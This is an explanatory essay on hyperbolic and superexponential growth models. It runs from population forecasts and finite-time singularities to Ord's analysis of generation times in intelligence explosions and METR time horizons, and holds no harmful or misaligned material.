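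The feedback probably reflected something real about how people lived, even though the prediction failed, because the rule roughly described population growth for centuries. But that long record was little assurance that the rule would continue to hold. It broke about half a century before the date when it predicted an infinite population, while the actual population was still below 5 billion. Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen the break some twenty years before it showed up in the total.

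### Fitting the curve again

Later estimates of past populations have shortened the period over which the 1960 formula works. Its results are within about 15% of Taagepera's averages from 1700 to 1990. For the year 1000, however, it gives 187 million people, compared with an average estimate of 281 million, and for the year 1 it gives less than half the estimated 214 million.

Yakovenko reaches a similar conclusion with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He adds an ordinary exponential term to the hyperbolic equation:

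dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Growth is close to exponential while N is small and the term N/T dominates, and it becomes hyperbolic once N is large enough for N²/C to dominate. One pair of constants fits the record up to about 1700 and gives a doubling time of roughly 1,900 years in the early millennia. Around 1693 the population starts to grow about four times as fast as before, and fitting the later record requires a new pair of constants. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

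The curve fitted to the years after 1700 reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960, while the one fitted to the earlier data does so in 3130. An analyst in 1700 with modern data and the right kind of equation would therefore have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because the constants were about to change. This undercuts the claim that Elizabeth I could have found the date to within 110 years.

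Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues used the reciprocal of the growth rate, the test that doesn't require guessing the date. They found nearly exponential growth from 1100 to 1680, then hyperbolic growth until about 1966, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2026. Their method requires smooth data, so they dropped outlying estimates and filtered the rest before calculating growth rates. The filtering may explain some of the neatness of their curve, but their start date for hyperbolic growth agrees well with Yakovenko's.

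Taagepera fits a single hyperbola to the whole period from 400 to 1900, with no break around 1700. The fit is mostly to within 5%, with a B of about 1.4 and a blow-up in 1980. If that fit is right, growth began to fall below the curve early in the twentieth century, and the 1960 paper predicted a later date because its data already included some of the slowdown. *Hominid evolution* (2010) gets a good fit to data before 2000 with a blow-up around 2040. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the constants, suggests that even a blow-up in 2100 fits reasonably well with k = 1.17. A later date can fit nearly as well as an earlier one if k rises to compensate.

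The refits disagree even more about what follows the hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces the blow-up with a peak, using a formula that physicists apply to quantities that approach zero without crossing it:

N(t) = C / √[(t_c − t)² + τ²]

Far from t_c, this formula is almost the original hyperbola. Near t_c, the constant τ, which he puts at 32 years, keeps the denominator above zero. The predicted population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The decline mirrors the rise because the formula is symmetric about its peak, but we cannot test that symmetry with data from before the peak.

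The forecast already looks doubtful. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, in which world population reached 8.06 billion in mid-2023. At the recent pace of about 80 million more people a year, the population would have passed his predicted maximum during 2025. His curve also has growth slowing to 0.4% a year by 2026, less than half the average rate of the past decade.

Taagepera modified the hyperbola so that it levels off at 10.2 billion. This version gives 8.0 billion for 2025, within 3% of the UN estimate, though it has five adjustable constants. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find that the growth rate since 1966 has been about 1.1 divided by the number of years since 1919. This formula gives 1.04% for 2025, close to the actual rate, and describes a population that rises in nearly a straight line. In the general equation, B fell from about +1 to about −0.9.

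The most recent attempt to describe all these phases with one equation is by two physicists. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model*, a paper that came out in a journal in May 2026, propose

dy/dt = (y/τ) · e^(K·y)

Here y is the population as a multiple of its level at the start of a period. If K is zero, growth is exponential. If K is negative, the growth rate falls as the population rises. If K is positive, the growth rate rises more steeply than any power of y, so y reaches infinity in a finite time, however small K is. The estimated value of K switched from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970.

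Their paper attracted attention for two dates. One is when the population could run away to infinity, "as early as 2053", but only if growth returned to its pre-1970 pattern. That date comes from the fit to 1929–1978, the weakest in the paper, which accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of population. Solving the same equation with the constants fitted to 1780–1948 puts the runaway near 2142. Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests* gives another date for it, 2078.

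The other date is 2064, by which the population might halve if a catastrophe suddenly cut the number of people the Earth can support to 2 billion. Zaccone told Gizmodo that this scenario is "not a forecast". Without such a catastrophe, the present slow growth continues in the equation, and the population reaches 74 billion in 2260, a number that Zaccone and Trachenko call unsustainable.

The runaway date also depends on the choice of equation. The physicists matched their equation to an existing curve for 1929–1978, in which the population grows as e^((t/τ)^1.52). That curve also grows faster than an exponential, but it gives a finite population for 2053 and every later year.

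## Growth faster than exponential that never reaches infinity

Many curves outgrow every exponential without ever becoming infinite, including the one Zaccone and Trachenko matched for 1929–1978. Even a growth rate that rises without limit doesn't imply a date at which the curve becomes infinite.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, gives an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* in which a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After t months, capability has multiplied by e^(0.05t²). That is sixfold after six months, 1,300-fold after a year and about 3 trillion-fold after two years, but it never becomes infinite.

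An analyst who assumed hyperbolic growth could still calculate a date from the reciprocal of the growth rate, which on a hyperbola falls steadily to zero at the blow-up. Doing this for Ord's example at different times gives these results:

| Month | Growth rate per month | Level (start = 1) | Blow-up predicted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.6 | month 6 |
| 6 | 60% | 6 | month 12 |
| 12 | 120% | 1,300 | month 24 |
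| 24 | 240% | 3 trillion | month 48 |

The predicted date is always twice as far from the start as the present is. If growth were truly hyperbolic, the calculation would give the same date whenever it was made, so a date that keeps moving later is a sign that the growth isn't hyperbolic.

### The blow-up condition

Ord gives a general test for any model in which the pace of growth depends only on the level, so that dA/dt = f(A), with f always positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

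time to blow-up = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite number, the model has a blow-up date. If it grows without bound, the model has none.

Equivalently, since a rise to infinity takes infinitely many doublings, a model reaches infinity in finite time only if its doubling times have a finite sum. That sum is infinite for exponential growth and finite for hyperbolic growth. Growth can also fall between the two, with doubling times that shrink towards zero but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is an example of such a sum: the terms approach zero, but the total grows without limit.

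The function f(A) = A·log A, multiplied by a constant that sets the pace, falls into this gap. It makes the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of the level. Suppose a quantity starts at 2 and takes a year to reach 4. The next three doublings take 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 years, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. The quantity is squared every year, so after t years it stands at 2^(2^t). This is a double exponential, the curve in Kurzweil's second version of his law, and its growth rate doubles every year.

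The table compares it with a hyperbola that has B = 1 and the same initial growth rate, 48% a year.

| Level | Double exponential: years from start | Hyperbola: years from start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 256 | 3 | 2.07 |
| 65,536 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 4.3 billion | 5 | 2.08 |

The double exponential is slightly ahead after the first doubling, and no one could tell the two curves apart using real data that stopped there. A year or so later, the hyperbola is infinite, while the double exponential has reached about 19.

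Ord suggests how this kind of growth could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each contributes in proportion to log A because having more colleagues gives them more to learn from. Total progress is then proportional to A·log A. Ord later found that Kurzweil had defended the same formula on the same grounds in 2003. Kurzweil preferred it to a power of A because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

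The roboticist Hans Moravec had explored the same gap in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which models computers as producing new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Knowledge grows exponentially if speed is proportional to knowledge, and becomes infinite at a finite date if speed is proportional to knowledge squared. Moravec could not solve the equations for the cases in between.

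In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) set the growth rate of x to x(1 + log x) and got a "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity". Squaring the logarithmic factor restored the singularity. Multiplying the original rate by a factor based on the logarithm of the logarithm gave a triple exponential without a singularity, and each further nested logarithm added another exponential.

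The range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time is narrow. No equation in the family with a feedback exponent falls within it, because any B above 0 gives a blow-up date. Ord accepts that, in continuous equations, slightly diminishing returns would be enough to move growth out of this range.

Measurements can't prove that growth will reach infinity in finite time, because a function could behave like A² over the whole measured range and like A·log A above it. Growth would then look hyperbolic for a long time without ever blowing up. Ord therefore treats a measured feedback exponent above zero as limited evidence for a singularity.

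### Growth in rounds

In a continuous equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, an AI system must be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one full round of a feedback loop the generation time. It can be seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for improving training methods, and decades for replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips.

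Suppose the generation time is one year, and each round adds A² to a level of A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Under the matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², the level reaches infinity after exactly one year, when the level that grows in rounds has only doubled.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, because each round adds only a finite amount. If the generation time is fixed, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so no singularity is possible, however large each improvement is. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, even one second.

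Ord turns this into a theorem. A model that grows in rounds has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up without bound.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. If the improvements add up to a finite amount, the level stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date and carry the level past every finite value.

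Two of Ord's examples show that doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level reaches a 620-digit number after four rounds, or about two years, but there is no singularity because the rounds shorten too slowly. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the level. This model has a singularity after about 100 years, although its level is still below 70 at the halfway point.

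Whether a curve has a blow-up date is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will grow in the meantime. Progress can also be dangerous without being superexponential. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into every year.

A short doubling time does not guarantee a short generation time. A loop that doubles its output each generation, with generations of one second, has the same doubling time as one that quadruples its output each generation, with generations of two seconds. In the example that adds A² every year, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. Ord proposes that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

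He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and a minimum changes the growth curve well before the calculated date of infinite growth. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and every round makes the system 50% more capable. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds finish by month 120. If no round can take less than a month, rounds stop getting shorter after the 24th, in month 110. Capability then grows exponentially, doubling about every seven weeks, and at month 120 it is about 650,000 times its starting level.

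### Faster machines that design faster machines

The best-known way to meet both of Ord's conditions is to let computers design faster computers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In that version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work. Once AI systems do the work, each doubling of their speed halves the time they need for the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. These times add up to four years, and speed increases without bound.

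Chalmers stresses that a speed explosion is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a cleverer one. Under Ord's theorem, there is no blow-up date if each machine is cleverer than the last but takes just as long to build. But if each machine is twice as fast as the last and only 10% cleverer, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years.

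The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), although his model was continuous and included a budget. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when the human computer-science community does the research, and faster as AI systems enlarge that community. If a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near it, but he still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

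Moravec's results show how much weaker the assumption about speed can be. The table starts with a generation time of two years and varies the speed of the nth generation of machines relative to the first.

| Speed of the nth generation | First four generation times, in years | Total time for all generations |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 2, 2, 2, 2 | infinite |
| n times as fast | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | infinite |
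| n² times as fast | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 | 3.3 years |
| twice as fast as the previous one | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |

Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if speed grows only in proportion to n², where n is the generation number, rather than doubling each time. Growth in proportion to n is too slow, although it still allows a million generations in 29 years. Moravec found the exact border with his nested logarithms. Chip-making is nowhere near able to keep up any of these schedules indefinitely, because new generations of chips have required more and more researchers and money, and a factory takes time to build however quickly its designers think.

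### A fixed delay removes the blow-up

Real research projects overlap, and new ideas appear all the time rather than in neat rounds. A delay has much the same effect in a continuous model. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one version of the feedback loop. In its model, AI systems do all the research, but an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed deployment delay. The difficulty of finding the next idea depends on the newest systems, including those not yet deployed.

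The theorem states that any fixed delay above zero prevents the blow-up, however strong the feedback. If the delay is three months, the workforce for the first three months consists of systems that already existed at the start, so progress over that period is finite. That progress determines the workforce for the next three months, so progress in that period is also finite, and the same holds for every later period.

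Li and colleagues give an example in which capability initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and the returns ratio (returns to research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find) is 1.386. Without a delay, capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, capability takes roughly 6.4 months to go from a million times its starting level to a trillion times, and another 6.4 to reach a trillion trillion times.

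The delay matters long before growth becomes that extreme. With the same constants, and a level that was constant before the start, the delayed equation gives only about a tenfold rise after 16.65 months. Without the delay, the level is already infinite by then. The constants are illustrative, not a forecast of AI progress.

The theorem assumes that every improvement takes effect only after a delay. Li and colleagues point out that it does not cover a system with a second feedback channel that acts instantly. It also does not cover a system in which AI shortens the delay. Ord notes that a blow-up then becomes possible again, but only if the delay approaches zero fast enough.

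### Whether this kind of growth has been neglected

Ord describes superexponential growth without a singularity as an "important but neglected class". The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones had already named it in 2017, calling it a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. They distinguished it from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

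They show how automation could lead to either. If machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology keeps improving at a constant rate, the result is Type I. The growth rate of output is then

g = (growth rate of technology) + (saving rate × level of technology) − (rate at which capital wears out)

Suppose these terms are initially 2%, 7% and 5% a year, so output grows at 2 + 7 − 5 = 4%. Technology improves by 2% a year, so it doubles every 35 years, and the middle term doubles with it. The growth rate rises to 11% after 35 years, 25% after 70 and 53% after 105, but output never becomes infinite.

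If machines also do all the research, the result is Type II growth. Better technology leads to more capital, which produces better technology, so the growth rates of both reach infinity at a finite date.

Aghion and colleagues also classified earlier writers, putting Kurzweil under Type I and Solomonoff under Type II, which fits the equations of both. They put Vinge under Type II as well, which is more doubtful because his argument about the limits of prediction doesn't need an infinite quantity. Trammell and Korinek's later survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, adopted the two types.

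Sandberg describes an older example, a 1979 model by Taagepera in which population growth becomes doubly exponential if the population is large before resources run short. Moravec also had a double exponential model by 2003. This kind of growth was therefore well known, at least to specialists.

Ord has a stronger case about the equations in common use. Recent models of AI research mostly use a power of A, so any superexponential growth in them has a blow-up date. Sandberg noticed that economists tended to choose equations for the growth of knowledge that ruled out explosive growth. Both choices leave out the middle case, where growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord adds the role of generation time to this earlier work. When a loop has strong feedback but can't become arbitrarily fast, the middle case is the normal result rather than a narrow gap between two kinds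 of equation.

### When a continuous equation is good enough

All real feedback takes time, but engineers still model it successfully with continuous equations. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps, each lasting about that long. The steps are usually too brief to notice, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough.

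A smooth curve accurately describes growth that happens in rounds only while each round changes the level by a small percentage. Suppose the first round raises a level of 1 by 1%, and the percentage gain rises in proportion to the level. The continuous equation reaches 10 after 90 rounds, 100 after 99 and infinity after 100. Calculated round by round, the level reaches 10 after about 92 rounds and 100 after about 103. The equation is only about 2% early in reaching 10, when the gain per round is still no more than about 10%, but it fails once a single round can double the level.

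Li and colleagues prove that a model in which ideas arrive at random approaches the continuous equation as the ideas become smaller and more frequent, provided each one takes effect immediately. If a laboratory finds a small improvement every day but deploys them all three months later, the three-month delay governs the feedback, however small the improvements are.

A continuous equation is therefore reasonable as long as the growth rate changes little during one generation time. With three-month rounds, it could describe an acceleration spread over decades, but it would be badly wrong about a takeoff that lasted a year.

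## What a model's infinite value says about the world

A continuous equation can produce a blow-up date even when the process it describes has none. People who fit hyperbolas still often treat the date as information about the world. Their argument has four steps:

1. Past data follow a hyperbola.
2. The data will keep following it until close to the blow-up date.
3. The quantity on the vertical axis is the one that matters.
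4. Something in the world will therefore break at or near that date.

Whether a quantity grows hyperbolically is an empirical question. World population grew roughly this way from about 1700 until the 1960s. But a hyperbolic curve can fit the past very well and still reach infinity at a meaningless date, either because the quantity stops following the curve before then or because it can become infinite without much happening.

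### Three readings of the infinity

Some economists think an infinite value refutes the model. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) quotes the economist Robert Solow, who could accept that a quantity will eventually pass any limit, but not that it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". According to *Financial bubbles* (2014), economists automatically discard models with a finite-time singularity, because they expect a model to have a solution at every date.

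Davidson, who wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, gives three replies:

- Most theories work only within limits. Newton's mechanics is accurate for objects that move much more slowly than light, and its failure at higher speeds doesn't make it wrong about cricket balls.
- There is a separate reason to expect the model to fail eventually. More output pays for more capital and better technology, which produce more output, until people are using the available physical resources as well as possible. This explains why output never becomes infinite, but it doesn't imply that the economy is already near the limit.
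- Some models, such as those of a Type I growth explosion, predict explosive growth without infinite output.

These replies answer Solow's objection, but if the equation stops working at some unknown time before the blow-up date t_c, then t_c isn't a forecast of anything until someone estimates how long before.

Others read the infinity as a warning that a different regime must take over. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted accelerating curves to about 2,000 years of population and output, and found that the curves reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. They wrote that singularities don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compared the date to the critical point of a phase transition, where the theory gives an infinite value but the finite size of a real system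 keeps it finite.

By their own account, population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted blow-up. They took this as a sign that the transition had already begun, since 80 years is only 4% of the record. But on a hyperbola with B = 1 and a blow-up in 2052, the population doubles between 1970 and 2011 and again by about 2031, so the model's fastest growth falls within that 4%. It is hard to see what result would count against the model if a slowdown 80 years early counts as a success.

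Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto make a more basic objection in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024). Simple growth equations leave out scarce resources and the other outside limits that slow real growth, so the researchers conclude that the blow-up date is "practically unrelated" to any slowdown. They also warn against being impressed by near misses. They call it a coincidence that one earlier fit put the singularity in GDP per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008.

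The most defensible reading is that the hyperbola is a useful approximation over a limited range. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone who models AI research expects an infinite result. These modelers claim that a hyperbola fits a substantial part of the path better than equally simple curves. Even a short-lived fit could cover an enormous rise in capability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reads Roodman's extrapolation of world output similarly. In *This Can't Go On*, he writes that "infinite growth" could mean the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits.

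### What stops the curve, and when

The error in the blow-up date depends on what stops the growth. If the limit is a high ceiling on the quantity's level, the date is almost exactly right. For example, a quantity that starts out growing at 3% a year with B = 1 would blow up in 33.3 years. If it can't exceed 1,000 times its starting level, and nothing slows it before then, it reaches that ceiling 12 days before the blow-up date. With a ceiling ten times higher, it gets there about one day before. If the 1,000-fold ceiling instead slows growth gradually, as on an S-curve, the quantity reaches half the ceiling about two months after the blow-up date.

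A limit on the pace of growth has a very different effect. To follow the hyperbolic curve to 1,000 times its starting level, the quantity would have to be doubling about every eight days by then. If it can't grow faster than 30% a year, it reaches that rate 3.3 years before the blow-up date, at 10 times its starting level. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every 2.3 years. On the blow-up date it is at 27 times its starting level, and its growth rate doesn't change.

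The feedback can also weaken, as it did when people began to have smaller families. The equation does not predict when this will happen.

Ord describes several possible ceilings on AI. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Energy is limited too, since the Solar System has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each impose a lower ceiling, and an intelligence explosion might stall even earlier because of flaws in the AI that started it. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would have to come close to perfect rationality.

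Ord thinks the most likely limit on the pace is a minimum generation time. He thinks even the fastest loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around itself, would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Once rounds stop getting shorter, growth becomes exponential if each round multiplies capability by the same factor, and linear if each round adds the same amount.

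A ceiling on one quantity can also limit the growth rate of another. Davidson considers a fully automated economy whose technology has reached its maximum. Output still grows, because machines can build more machines, but its growth rate stops rising. If each dollar of capital produces two dollars of output a year, the economy saves 20% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year, growth settles at 40 − 5 = 35% a year. Growth could continue at that rate until physical resources ran short.

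Combining a minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability gives the path that Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might follow. It has four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at a slow rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and capability grows exponentially at a fast rate.
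4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

In the earlier example of shortening rounds, each round made a system 50% more capable and took 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one month. We can see where the blow-up date falls on a four-phase path by assuming that rounds took a steady 12 months before month 0 and that capability can't exceed a trillion times its month-0 level.

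| Phase | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow exponential | before 0 | 20.5 months |
| Acceleration | 0 to 110 | falls from 20.5 months to 1.7 |
| Fast exponential | 110 to about 150 | 1.7 months |
| Levelling off | from about 150 | gets longer and longer |

An analyst who extended the acceleration would predict a blow-up in month 120. The acceleration ends in month 110, and capability reaches half its ceiling about three years after month 120. Month 120 falls in the middle of the fast exponential phase, when the growth rate is constant. The analyst would still have been right to expect enormous growth.

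### Steady growth has a ceiling too

An exponential can't continue forever either. Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing at 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar, earlier calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, who found that an economy would grow 10²⁰⁰-fold in 10,000 years if it kept doubling every 15 years.

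Energy would limit growth sooner. Karnofsky cites an estimate that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* adds that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds at length to readers who told him that economic value doesn't have to use up materials, because people could keep finding better ways to use the same atoms. He had already accepted in the original essay that several world-size economies per atom are imaginable, but only if life changed far more than it has in all of history so far. He thinks it much more likely that new ideas and resources will run out first.

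This arithmetic doesn't make a 2% exponential a bad description of the past century, and by the same standard, a hyperbola's infinite value isn't enough to reject its fit to the past.

The important difference is how soon each curve reaches a limit. At 2% growth a year, the limit is thousands of years away. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

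### When the infinity comes from the measure

Even if a curve stays hyperbolic right up to its blow-up date, whether anything breaks then depends on what the vertical axis measures.

Chess is a convenient example because it has several measures of the same ability. One is strength, defined so that a player ten times as strong as another has ten-to-one odds of beating them. Another is the Elo rating, which is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a tenfold increase adds 400 points. Ord notes that the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, which means that their strength has grown exponentially.

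Suppose a program's strength grows hyperbolically with B = 1 and matches a human champion's ten years before the blow-up date. The champion doesn't improve, and there are no draws.

| Time to blow-up | Program's strength (champion = 1) | Elo lead | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 year | 10 | 400 | 91% |
| 5 weeks | 100 | 800 | 99% |
| 4 days | 1,000 | 1,200 | 99.9% |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

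The Elo lead rises much more slowly than strength, but it becomes infinite on the same date, because if a quantity passes every finite level, its logarithm does too. Taking logarithms can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity. One analyst who uses strength and another who uses Elo might therefore disagree about whether growth is superexponential, but they would agree on whether it has a blow-up date.

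The share of games won can't exceed 100%, so it has no singularity. On the blow-up date, the champion has no chance of winning. Changing to a bounded measure can make a singularity disappear.

Physicists call an infinity that depends on the choice of measure a coordinate singularity. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of black holes in which a quantity becomes infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and disappears in better ones. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates, which makes it an essential singularity. Ord applies this distinction to AI, using the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability.

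A machine that does one task an hour and fails at 4% of them runs for 25 hours between failures on average. If its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year, that average rises to 33 hours, then 50, then 100, and becomes infinite in the fourth year. The average follows an exact hyperbola with B = 1, because its reciprocal, the failure rate, falls by the same amount every year. Over those four years, the machine's reliability rises only from 96% to 100%, in equal steps.

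Changing the plotted variable can always remove an infinity. For example, y/(1 + y) approaches 1 as y becomes infinite. It is therefore better to ask whether the world could be in the state that the model describes at the blow-up date. A machine that never fails at a certain task is possible, at least in principle, but a planet with infinitely many people is impossible whichever variable is plotted.

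### An infinite METR time horizon

The METR time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. If an AI system could complete every task that human experts can, however long, at least half the time, its 50% time horizon would be infinite by definition. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* concludes that if such a system is ever built, the long-term trend must be faster than exponential and become vertical on the date the system is deployed. It also notes that an infinite horizon "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI".

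*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the first conclusion. If an AI system has any constant chance of a fatal error at each step, it will almost certainly fail at a long enough task. At a 1% chance per hour of human work, the 50% horizon is 69 hours. At 0.1% it is 693 hours, and it becomes infinite only if the chance falls to zero. The post argues that the horizon measures both the ability to solve hard problems and the ability to stay reliable over many steps. An AI system might solve hard problems as well as people do and still have a finite horizon because it is not reliable enough.

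The disagreement is mainly about whether AI systems can recover from their mistakes. People make mistakes every day but still finish projects that take years, because they find and correct most of those mistakes. The post's argument applies only to uncorrected errors, and it doesn't show that these must occur at a constant rate.

Ord points out that a system with an infinite horizon could still be worse than people at learning from few examples, continuing to learn or being creative. Another system might be far more capable at harder problems of the same kind. An infinite horizon would not necessarily make AI research faster either, because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

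The time horizon is an uneven scale even at lengths that METR can measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily outside this range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A bend in the graph could reflect this unevenness rather than a change in the pace of progress. METR also says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they couldn't show a horizon approaching infinity.

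### Milestones and efficiency

A measure can also be misleading because of how people constructed it. Several writers have fitted hyperbolas to lists of major events in the universe's history. Bellina and colleagues reproduce one such list, based on work by Modis and Kurzweil, which has 27 milestones from the first stars to the internet. Their formula for the number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. By this formula, an event as important as the Industrial Revolution should now happen about once a year. A simpler explanation is that people remember recent events in more detail and divide them more finely.

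Models of AI research use a more solid quantity, but often not the one people have in mind when they talk about an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that many of these models measure efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. The total supply of AI labour is this efficiency multiplied by computing power. If efficiency becomes infinite, the model has an unlimited number of AI workers, but they are no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion.

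Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But unlimited labour wouldn't necessarily be enough to do everything that people can. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that in fields without such a check, progress might stall even with unlimited computing power. AI systems could then pass the date at which their modelled efficiency becomes infinite and still be worse than people at some kinds of work.

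## What the long record of economic growth supports

World output has grown much faster than exponentially since 10,000 BCE, but people who accept this disagree about the shape of the curve. Some fit one hyperbola to the whole record. Others see a sequence of exponentials, with a steady growth rate under hunting, a higher one under farming, and an even higher one under industry. A third group sees a single transition, from slow growth with no clear trend to the fast, steady growth of the past two centuries.

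The hyperbola goes to infinity around the middle of this century. A sequence of exponentials suggests that the growth rate could jump again, while a one-off transition gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The usual explanation for a hyperbola joins two older ideas about population. Thomas Malthus argued that numbers grow until income falls to the level at which births only just replace deaths. The economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines them in four steps:

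1. Output depends on technology, the number of workers and a fixed amount of land, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Better technology raises income for a while, and the population grows until income falls back. If a third of output goes to landowners, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and everyone can use the invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population.
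4. Population grows three times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is proportional to the population too.

The growth rate of the population p is c·p/(1 − α), where c is the rate at which each person improves technology and 1 − α is land's share of output. This is the general growth equation with B = 1, which von Foerster and his co-authors had fitted in 1960 without an economic model.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from a million years ago to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. His estimates of B range from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on whether he included the 1970s and 1980s and how much weight he gave to long intervals. He warned against relying on the exact values because quite different ones fit almost as well.

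Kremer's theory predicts that hyperbolic population growth will end before the population becomes infinite, but it doesn't predict when. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, and once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per person rises. Richer parents then have smaller families, and population growth slows.

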